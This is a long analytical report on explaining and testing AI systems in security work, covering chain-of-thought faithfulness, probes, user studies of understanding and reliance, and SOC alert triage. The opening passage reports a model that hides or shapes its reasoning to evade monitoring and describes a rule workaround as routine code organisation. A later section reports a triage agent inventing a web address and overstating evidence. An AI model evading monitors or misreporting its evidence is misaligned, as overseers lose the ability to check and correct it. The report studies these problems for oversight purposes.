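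OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but it remained in two tests. In those tests, as in the nationality problem, a change introduced by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. In a coding test, Astra often described a way round the rules as an ordinary step in organising the code. OpenAI did not think this was necessarily deliberate.

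A test suite from 2026, CoT-Control, measures whether a model can shape its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. In one example, the testers asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Without written reasoning, Astra can also do far more than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

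OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) qualifies these findings. It reports that they came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

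The company tested its own product, but the result is unwelcome to the company, which makes it more credible. The limits are less reassuring for security work than they sound, because the shorter and less informative chains also appeared in ordinary tests, where nobody had told Astra to hide anything, and because recommending yes or no on a short file may well need little written reasoning.

OpenAI does not know why Astra has so much more control over its chain of thought, though it is quite confident that the model's architecture is not the cause. Astra uses "looped transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared the precedent this architecture set, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque.

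An agency can run a version of the hint test itself by giving the model two copies of a file that differ only in the suspect's nationality. It then checks whether the recommendation changes and whether the rationale mentions nationality. It would need many such pairs, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next.

### Reading a model's internal representations

Researchers can also look inside the model for what the text leaves out. As a language model processes a file, each of its layers represents the file as long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise from those numbers whether, for example, the model is treating the file as a test. A probe works even when the chain of thought is empty. OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

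A probe can show that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, researchers change the model's internal numbers and see whether its answer changes, which is the removal check applied inside the model.

A judge cannot use the fact that a certain pattern in layer 40 was unusually active until someone works out what the pattern stands for, and it is easy to read too much into it. Warnecke and colleagues give an example from feature attribution. Their source-code system highlighted two tokens that an analyst would naturally read as the sizes of two blocks of memory, 50 and 100 characters. But the software had replaced the numbers with placeholders before the network received the code, so the network could not have compared the sizes.

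A useful translation would state what the specialists think the model did, how often their method is wrong, and what happened when they intervened. Suppose a probe flags 90 per cent of the files in which the model relies on nationality and 2 per cent of the files in which it doesn't. If the model relies on nationality in one file in a hundred, only about 31 per cent of the flags are correct. The judge needs to know that 31 per cent figure and whether the recommendation changed when the specialists suppressed the pattern the probe detected.

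### Should high-stakes decisions use only simple models?

Some researchers object to explaining opaque models at all. As Jacobs and colleagues summarise it, they argue that explanations added afterwards are often unreliable and can mislead, so important decisions should use models that people can inspect directly, such as small decision trees or weighted sums. The model is then its own explanation, so there is no need to test whether the two match. They also dispute the common belief that opaque models are more accurate.

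Jacobs and colleagues argue that network security data are so complex that replacing opaque models with simple ones is generally impractical. They prefer to build a complex model and then extract a decision tree from it to examine how it works. Simple types of model can also be too large to follow. The full tree they extracted from the Heartbleed classifier had 899 nodes, and nobody could understand it until they cut it down to its main branches.

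But their own results partly support the critics. The VPN network looked nearly perfect because of a flaw in the data, and three questions did just as well. A complex model's apparent advantage in accuracy over a simple one may disappear on data gathered elsewhere, and developers have not shown that they need the complex model until they have tested both on such data.

Some developers are trying to avoid the choice by building the explanation into a complex model. In *DeepWeave* (2026), an intrusion detector computes its answer through explicit rules and shows the ones it used. Removing those rules (2.4 conditions on average) reduced the probability of the original answer to 11 per cent of what it had been. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports that its model, which also has built-in explanations, did best on several tests, but that an older method,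 which hides parts of the input, performed better in one. Both results come from the developers' own tests.

The case for simple models is strongest when a score is used as evidence against a person, because that person or a judge may need to challenge the rule that produced it. The case is much weaker when a program only suggests what an analyst should read next and the analyst then gathers evidence that does not depend on the score. A strict requirement to use simple models would also exclude large language models, since no small decision tree can summarise a thousand intercepted messages. An agency could reasonably use a language model to find the important messages and still keep the model's recommendation out of the warrant application.

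## Testing whether a person understands the system

An explanation can be faithful and still leave its reader with a wrong idea of the system. An agency that trains analysts or briefs judges therefore has to find out what they learned. Asking them whether they understood is easy but unreliable, because people routinely overrate their understanding of how things work.

### Why asking people is a poor test

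In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that tested their knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

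One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. An analyst who opens a ranked list of accounts every morning could easily make the same mistake.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion in people who read AI explanations. They asked 107 online volunteers to act as lenders. A program predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven facts, and coloured cells showed each fact's share of the prediction, as calculated by SHAP. Volunteers rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 after seeing only the predictions, and at 4.75 after exploring the shares. They then answered eight questions about what the program would predict for new applicants. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected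 from guessing. Their ratings stayed at about 4.6 during the test and fell to 3.64 only when they saw their marks, which left them less confident than before they saw any explanation.

The shares can mislead people about the login program from the previous section. Someone who adds the new country's share, 0.35, to the starting score of 0.05 would expect a new country alone to produce a score of 0.40, but the program gives 0.25.

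Researchers still rely on self-ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that when a language model wrote text to explain charts of AI explanations, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. The readers may have learned something, but these ratings don't measure that. Chromik's volunteers also reported a gain, which disappeared when they saw their results.

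*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. Participants said whether different explanations helped them understand how a language model had reached its answer. They rated the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, lowest, calling it helpful in 56.5 per cent of responses. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that a separate process had produced after the answer.

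*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes work in which seeing inside a simple model improved people's measured understanding of it but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood it.

### Five better tests

A better test makes people use what they know. The questions below are about the login program, which flags logins from a new country in the middle of the employee's night.

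| Test | Example | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output on new cases | Will the program flag a login from a new country at midday? | General behaviour |
| Say what change would reverse the output | It flagged a midnight login from Tokyo. What would have stopped it? | Reason for one output |
| Identify cases where it will fail | Which of these ten logins will it get wrong? | Limits |
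| Describe its purpose and limits in one's own words | What is the program for, and what can it not tell you? | Purpose and data, and limits |
| Decide well with its help | Which of these logins should the team investigate? | No single kind: whether people can use what they know |

None of the five tests measures whether a person knows how the model works internally, which few people in the chain from analyst to judge need to know. Specialists who do need to know could be tested by having them predict what will happen when someone alters one part of the model.

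Prediction questions need new cases, because people can remember old ones. They also need to include enough cases flagged by the program. Otherwise, a person could score well by always answering "no flag".

People who predict a system's outputs equally well may differ in their ability to change them. The 2022 survey cites a study in which people's results differed when they had to change outputs, but not when they only had to predict them. Results can also depend on the questions used in the test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether a language model's reasons for one answer helped people predict its answers to altered versions of the question. The reasons helped, despite doubts about whether they reflect how the model reached its answer, but the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. An agency should therefore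 test people on changes that matter in its work, such as a different hour or country, rather than on random rewordings.

The third test is the hardest to pass by repeating an explanation. To spot the login program's failures, a person has to remember that it can't tell a travelling employee from a thief, and work out that it would miss a thief who logs in from the employee's own country at noon. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people a faulty mental model and unwarranted trust. People with a faulty model might do well on ordinary cases but fail this test.

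For the fourth test, two markers could score each description against a list of points written beforehand, which should include what the explanation left out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found explanations easy when they understood what was on the page, even if they misjudged what was missing. A good question for a judge is therefore one she can't answer from the file, such as how often the tool is wrong about accounts of this type, and the right response is that she doesn't know.

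Writing a description can also correct overconfidence. Chromik and colleagues supervised another 40 people, recruited through a university, as they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the loan program behaved. These participants' average self-rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 before anyone marked their work. The online volunteers' ratings did not fall significantly at this stage.

### Measuring reliance

The fifth test needs careful scoring. Over-reliance means accepting an incorrect output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Suppose a system labels each of 100 accounts as hostile or harmless and is right about 80 of them. A reader either accepts each label or rejects it and chooses the other one.

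| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 76 | 70 |
| Right outputs rejected (under-reliance) | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (over-reliance) | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 5 | 14 |
| All outputs accepted | 91 | 76 |
| Final decisions that are right | 81 | 84 |

The reader's score is the number of right outputs accepted plus the number of wrong outputs rejected. It rises from 81 (76 + 5) before training to 84 (70 + 14) after. Trust, measured as the number of outputs accepted, falls from 91 to 76, so an agency that measured only trust would conclude that the training had failed. Before training, the reader's checking added only one point to the score, since accepting every output would have scored 80.

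The training removed nine errors of over-reliance and added six of under-reliance. This is an improvement unless wrongly rejecting an output does at least one and a half times as much harm as wrongly accepting one.

The calculation also assumes that there are only two possible answers. If there are more, a reader can correctly reject a wrong output and then choose another wrong answer. If the reader finds the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong output, the same training makes the reader more sceptical but lowers the score from 78.5 (76 + 2.5) to 77 (70 + 7).

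### Experiments with simpler models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online volunteers estimated the prices of New York apartments. One group worked without a model. The other four groups saw the same predictions, but the model used two or eight features, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

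Volunteers who saw the two-feature formula did best on the first of the five tests, guessing what the model would predict. On the fifth, they did no better than people who had the hidden eight-feature model. They followed the model's predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers also deliberately included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate for this apartment was far too high. Volunteers who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new volunteers and lower prices, gave the same result.

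Too much information seems to have been the problem. When the researchers added text that pointed out unusual apartments, the difference between visible and hidden formulas almost disappeared. In another of the experiments, volunteers wrote down their own estimates before they met the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Analysts could likewise record a view of an account before they see its score. (This last comparison is between separate experiments, so something else may explain the improvement.)

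In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help when a person and an AI system are about equally good at a task. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

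On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

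When the system was wrong about a book review, however, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the system less.

### Pooling the results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

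The useful comparison depends on whether the system may act by itself. Software can block a network connection without anyone's approval, so a defence team should ask whether adding a person improves on the software alone. The law doesn't allow software to approve a warrant, so the useful comparison there is between a judge who uses AI and one who doesn't.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, but relative skill did. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better, perhaps because people who are worse at the task are also worse at recognising when the system is wrong.

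In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, although the range of plausible values ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

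No study in the set varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain their results. Bansal and colleagues told people after every case whether they had been right, and showing explanations with a confidence score was still no better than showing the score alone. Feedback probably helps people use explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Learning from outcomes is difficult in security work because an analyst who stops investigating an account may never find out whether it was hostile. Training on old cases with known outcomes would give analysts that feedback.

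### Do the older results hold for language models?

The exact figures from these experiments are out of date. The apartment model was a weighted sum, Bansal's system was a small language model by today's standards, and the experiments in the meta-analysis were all published by June 2023. Current models write fluent explanations and are better than most volunteers at many tasks. If the finding about relative skill still holds, adding a person will reduce accuracy more often than it used to.

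The 2026 study of false trust suggests that explanations still make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Participants who found a reasoning trace helpful tended to conclude that the answer was right. When they found it unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong. Poor traces were therefore a useful warning, which would be lost if a model learned to write more convincing traces without improving its answers.

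According to the National Academies, people tend to trust an explanation that uses the language of their own field, whatever its content, just as they might trust someone who talks like a pilot. Language models can easily produce such language. Asking a model for more detail may not help, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to answers from AI can increase the illusion of understanding.

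The study of self-explanations is more encouraging, because people got better at predicting the model's answers. But in the apartment experiments, people who were better at predicting the system were not better at deciding when to trust it, and the same may be true here. A convincing study of current models would test the same people on both.

### A study that an agency could run

An agency that wants to know whether explanations help its analysts should test the analysts who will use them, on closed cases with known outcomes. It needs at least three groups working on the same cases: one with no AI, one with only the system's score, and one with the score and an explanation. Without the score-only group, the beer experiment would have seemed to show that explanations raised accuracy from 82 to 88 per cent, when the whole gain came from showing people the system's answer and its confidence.

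The mix of cases in a test should match the mix analysts see on the job. In the invented example at the start of this report, about eight of every 100 flagged accounts were hostile. If half the accounts in the test were hostile, analysts would learn to expect far more of them than they will see in practice.

The system's error rate matters just as much. Before training, the reader in the worked example accepted 95 per cent of right outputs and rejected 25 per cent of wrong ones. After training, the figures were 87.5 and 70 per cent. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, the reader's accuracy is

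before training: 0.95*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)

after training: 0.875*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*).

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.86, so training that improves accuracy with a mediocre system can reduce it with a good one. For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the training would lower accuracy from 91.5 to 86.6 per cent, assuming the reader behaved the same way.

Some errors are too rare to appear in a realistic sample. In the invented case, only ten of the 98,911 accounts that the program did not flag were hostile, so testers would have to plant some of these errors in the test. They should report the results for planted errors separately, and weight them by the real error rate before estimating overall accuracy. Participants should know that the system can be wrong, but not where. Nobody should plant errors in live work.

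A standard formula gives a rough minimum for the number of decisions in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates being compared. The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of finding one that isn't there. Telling 81 per cent accuracy from 84 per cent takes about 2,500 decisions per group, or 50 analysts with 50 cases each. More are needed in practice, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60 to 45 per cent takes only about 170 decisions on wrong outputs per group, or 17 analysts with ten planted errors each. A small agency will therefore learn more from planted errors than from overall accuracy.

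Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a pilot to set their sample size and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. An agency can register its predictions privately by filing them with someone outside the project, which stops it from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards.

The agency should repeat the test some weeks later with new cases. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, a university thesis, reports that a second session could again reduce how much people overestimate their understanding, and by more than the first session did. People may not stay cautious for long after finding out once how little they know. A retest after each major update would also identify analysts who still think the system works as the old version did.

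### Can volunteers stand in for analysts and judges?

Most of this evidence comes from online participants who earned a few dollars for assessing beer reviews or apartments. The results may not apply to cleared analysts, who have years of experience, or to judges, who weigh evidence for a living. Both groups also have more time and much more reason to be careful.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the illusion of understanding, which researchers have found in experts as well as novices. Seniority may not make it much worse either. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found in three studies with 607 people that power increased general overconfidence but had only a small effect on this illusion. (They manipulated power or measured how powerful people felt, and did not study senior officials as such.)

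Extra care helps only a little. Chromik's supervised participants spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, while the online volunteers spent 3.8 minutes and answered 2.66 correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose data included doctors, students and online workers, also found no significant difference between types of participant in how well people and AI worked together, but this does not prove that the groups are alike.

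The objection is stronger when it concerns how well professionals decide. Combinations of person and system did best when the person was better than the system, and expertise can give a person that advantage. An experienced analyst might reject wrong outputs that a volunteer would accept. But volunteers were often told the right answer immediately, and analysts rarely are. An effect measured in a laboratory could therefore be larger or smaller in an agency. Experiments with security practitioners and on national security scenarios more closely resemble the real work.

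The laboratory results are more useful as a guide to what an agency should measure. They show that people can become more confident, like an explanation more and even predict the system better without making better decisions. An agency has no good reason to assume its own staff are different.

A test for judges can be useful without any statistics, because it shows what one person has misunderstood. A trainer could give a judge an invented application with a score of 0.93 and ask how many of 100 such accounts would be hostile. If she answers 93, she needs to learn about calibration and base rates before she reads a real application.

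## Judging AI alerts in cyber defence

An analyst in a security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates alerts) can judge dozens of AI scores in a shift, while a minister may see only a few in a year. This makes cyber defence one of the easier fields in which to study people who use AI in their jobs, rather than volunteers.

### Following one alert

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) includes a short log that shows how little information an analyst may have. Just after 14:05, someone outside an organisation's network fails twice to log in remotely as the user jsmith, then succeeds. Within a minute, the same outside address starts sending data to a machine inside the network, first 10 megabytes and then 50.

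Software on the network and on individual computers detects such events and raises low-level alerts. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which a central system groups and ranks these alerts before an analyst sees them. She sees one entry in a queue, perhaps with a score. She has to infer which events the software grouped together, and whether the score reflects how unusual the activity is, how likely an attack is or how much harm an attack would do.

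Triage is the quick decision to dismiss an alert or pass it on, and it usually falls to entry-level analysts. An alert might show failed logins, an address and transfers on jsmith's account. The analyst can't tell from this whether jsmith mistyped her password in a hotel and then uploaded her holiday photographs, so the analyst has to judge whether an innocent explanation like that would account for all of the evidence.

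If she passes the alert on, a more experienced colleague investigates. He checks the firewall's records, looks up the address in reports on known attackers and searches for other machines the address contacted. As with the flagged account in the warrant case, he must not count a fact again if it already contributed to the score.

The analyst might respond by blocking the address or disabling jsmith's account. The analyst has to weigh two possible mistakes, which *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out are not equally harmful. A needless investigation wastes time, while a missed attack may give an intruder broad access to the network.

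Finally, someone closes the alert and records what it was. Engineers may use that label to retrain the software, or write an exclusion so that similar activity no longer raises an alert. The analyst sees only the outcome she or a colleague recorded, and has to infer whether it was right, since an intruder she missed will probably stay hidden. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exclusion for jsmith's hotel would also hide a thief who used her password from the same hotel.

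### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the software examines 1,000,000 network sessions a day, of which 100 are hostile. It catches 95 per cent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. That gives 95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so precision is 95 divided by 1,095, or about 9 per cent.

Stefan Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that when attacks are rare, the rate of false alarms matters far more than the share of attacks caught. If the software caught all 100 hostile sessions, precision would still be only about 9 per cent. If it instead cut the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, there would be about 100 false alerts and precision would rise to 49 per cent. For nine alerts in ten to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 95,000.

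A supplier could truthfully tell an official that this tool is "95 per cent accurate" at detecting attacks, because it raises an alert for 95 of every 100 attacks. The official needs to know how likely an alert is to be real, and will probably take the figure to mean that 95 of every 100 alerts are real, when 91 of every 100 are false.

An alert with a 9 per cent chance of being real can still be worth having, because investigation adds evidence. The odds that it is real are 95 to 1,000. Each new fact multiplies those odds by how often it turns up in real attacks divided by how often it turns up in false alarms. Suppose the outside address is on a current list of attackers' servers in 50 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms. Finding it there multiplies the odds by ten, giving 950 to 1,000, or a 49 per cent chance. A second fact of the same strength would raise the chance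 to about 90 per cent, but only if the two facts are independent.

### What practitioners say about alerts

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of analysts' views of security alarms. According to Rastogi and colleagues, it emphasises that alerts should be reliable, explainable and valuable in context. A qualitative study is a good way to learn what analysts find wrong with alarms, but it can't measure how many alarms are false across the industry, so the 99 per cent in the title should not be quoted as a measured rate.

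"False" also covers two problems. A rule may report something that did not happen, or it may correctly detect a large transfer at night that turns out to be the daily backup. Better detection software can fix the first problem, but somebody has to know the organisation to recognise the backup.

Mink and colleagues asked practitioners about machine-learning tools and explanations of their outputs. In Rastogi and colleagues' summary, practitioners lacked explanations that gave enough context and that they could act on. The study covers a broad range of security work but offers little evidence about alert triage. In its published list of participants' tasks, eight did reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works), eight assessed vulnerabilities, and only four analysed alerts.

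Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. Nine of the interviewees did triage, eleven responded to incidents, and four hunted for hidden threats or held senior posts. Interviewees wanted to know what had triggered an alert and what to do next. They rarely mentioned using charts that show how much each feature contributed while they were working on a live alert. One wanted to know what the software had based a percentage on, such as logs or past incidents.

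This is the largest of the three studies, but it mainly records preferences. Participants passed the survey on to colleagues, which tends to over-represent well-connected people. The paper's "trust-explainability curve", on which trust peaks at a moderate level of detail, is based on how researchers coded interview remarks, not on measured decisions. Worryingly, participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. In earlier experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, so analysts liking a tool's explanations is not a good reason for a centre to choose it.

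### An experiment with four kinds of explanation

Rajhans measured the decisions of twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students, who each judged whether 16 simulated alerts were real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. An AI system made a recommendation for every alert, and each participant saw four alerts with each kind of explanation. The combined version showed a confidence bar and, underneath it, written reasons that participants could open.

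| | Confidence display | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The design has strengths, since everyone used all four kinds, Rajhans varied their order, and two senior analysts checked the right answers beforehand. But each column is based on only 96 decisions. By the formula in the previous section, that is about enough to distinguish 65 per cent from 82 per cent, while distinguishing 78 from 82 would take roughly 1,600 decisions for each kind. Rajhans found no statistically significant difference between 78 and 82 per cent.

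The experiment also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations and no group that worked without AI, so it can rank the four displays but can't show that any of them is better than no explanation or no AI. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right, so readers can't tell over-reliance from under-reliance. The paper measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted.

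Written reasons were quick to read, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. I expect this more modest result to hold in other settings.

 Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the paper's own guidelines preliminary.

### Language models in working centres

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 per cent of the questions were about computer commands, typically what a command found during an investigation does. Another 22 per cent were about writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11 per cent were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent of the questions.

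Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decisions themselves. But the study's set-up suggests another explanation. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so asking it for a verdict on an alert would have made little sense. The study also didn't measure speed or accuracy, and GPT-4 is now more than three years old. *AI cybersecurity study*, from CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, says a follow-up will use two years of data.

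An agent that can investigate gives a better test. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre and built an agent there. The agent looked up suspicious addresses, searched the logs, identified the device and its owner, and drafted the analyst's report. It could read the centre's systems but not change them. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets (logged alerts) between late April and the end of July 2026.

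The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text on 91 per cent of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67 per cent and its recommendation on 69 per cent. They often had context that the agent lacked. The agent labelled 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a tunnelling service, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network full of students' own devices.

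Analysts mostly checked whether the agent's evidence was real. They were reluctant to use its written summaries of lookups, even correct ones, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Use grew after the researchers made the software attach a screenshot of each source page, but only three tickets date from before the change, so the comparison is weak. A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but not that it was relevant. In one case, an alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background, and the agent wrote as if that malware were on the machine. A genuine screenshot of the page would not have supported that claim.

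Analysts seldom questioned the agent directly. They sent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets, and just six messages asked for raw evidence. On one ticket, an analyst asked where a web address in the draft had come from, and the agent turned out to have invented it.

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry about over-trust, and analysts did reject alarmist verdicts. In all seven outright conflicts, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. But the published counts imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the data can't show whether the agent and the analyst both missed an attack.

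### Does speed cost accuracy or skill?

The evidence that the agent saves time is weak. One of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes with the agent, against an estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another had a median of 7.6 minutes, against an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30 to 50 per cent, but the analysts guessed their own baselines and chose which tickets to give the agent.

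Banstola and colleagues cite work by Kramer and others with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. A language model working alone often left critical details out of its summaries or introduced errors. Analysts could save effort and produce more readable summaries by working with the model. But Raff and colleagues cite a study in which security professionals didn't benefit from generative AI or recognise its errors, and did no better than learners who didn't have it.

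No one has measured how using AI affects analysts' skill in these centres. One analyst at the university said that the agent freed time to go deeper into each ticket, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts presumably learned that tunnels are normal on that network by working tickets by hand, and student analysts stay for only one or two years. A centre could measure the effect on skill by having analysts work a few tickets a month without the agent and comparing their results over time.

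*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied 25 practitioners. Most valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance on the models was a central concern.

### Alerts closed without investigation

Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, 62 per cent of which staff ignore. Leaving low-ranked alerts unread can be sensible when most are false, but it becomes a failure when those alerts are recorded as investigated. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes reports that dismiss an alert with phrases like "this poses no issue" and give no concrete reason. Missing uncertainty is another warning sign. Before filing 26 of the university's tickets, analysts deleted the uncertainty the agent had stated. They may well have resolved it, but a later reader needs to know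 how.

The first remedy is to reduce false alerts, which would shrink the queue quickly, as the base-rate arithmetic shows. The second is to require analysts to name, in each closing note, the record they based their decision on. The university's screenshots suggest that analysts will attach such evidence if it takes no extra work.

A centre should also have someone reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict. Suppose analysts in the worked example wrongly close five of the 95 true alerts each day, along with all 1,000 false ones. If the second investigator recognises any attack in the sample, checking 50 closed alerts a day has about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, and over ten days the chance of finding at least one missed attack rises to 92 per cent. None of these studies tested whether reinvestigating a sample makes analysts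 more careful.

### Explanations that only confirm a first impression

An analyst who has already decided that a flagged user is harmless may read the software's explanation only when its verdict matches hers. The explanations then make her more confident without correcting her mistakes. A security operations centre can check for this by recording her first judgement, then comparing how often and for how long she reads explanations of verdicts that match it and of those that don't.

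There is little direct evidence of the habit, but there are hints of it. In Rajhans's experiment, 42 per cent of participants said that they glanced at confidence displays and rarely inspected the details. At the university, analysts tended either to keep nearly all of a draft or to write their own, and they reused less of a draft when its verdict conflicted with theirs. They could also rewrite the agent's instructions to follow their own routines. Median reuse was 98 per cent on tickets where they had done so, compared with 70 per cent under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues present the higher reuse as a success, and it may be, but an agent that follows an analyst's routine is also less likely to detect what the routine leaves out.

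One remedy, which the apartment experiments also suggested, is for the analyst to record her own view before she sees the software's. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying an AI system's output reduced over-reliance but risked making people reject good advice. Another remedy is to display the evidence for and against an attack together, so that she sees both. Rajhans recommends including counter-evidence but did not test its effect separately. Warning analysts about the problem is unlikely to be enough. Raff and colleagues cite studies in which training people on the risks of AI did not remove automation bias.

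### Scores read as probabilities

As in the warrant case, a score of 0.93 can be far too high if hostile examples were commoner in training than in real traffic. If the score was calibrated on the training data, and attacks look the same in both places, then

real odds = score's odds × (odds of an attack in real traffic ÷ odds of an attack in the training data).

A score of 0.93 means odds of 0.93 to 0.07, or about 13.3 to 1. If half the training examples were hostile but only one in 10,000 real sessions is, the real odds are 13.3 × 1/9,999, or about a 0.13 per cent chance that the session is hostile.

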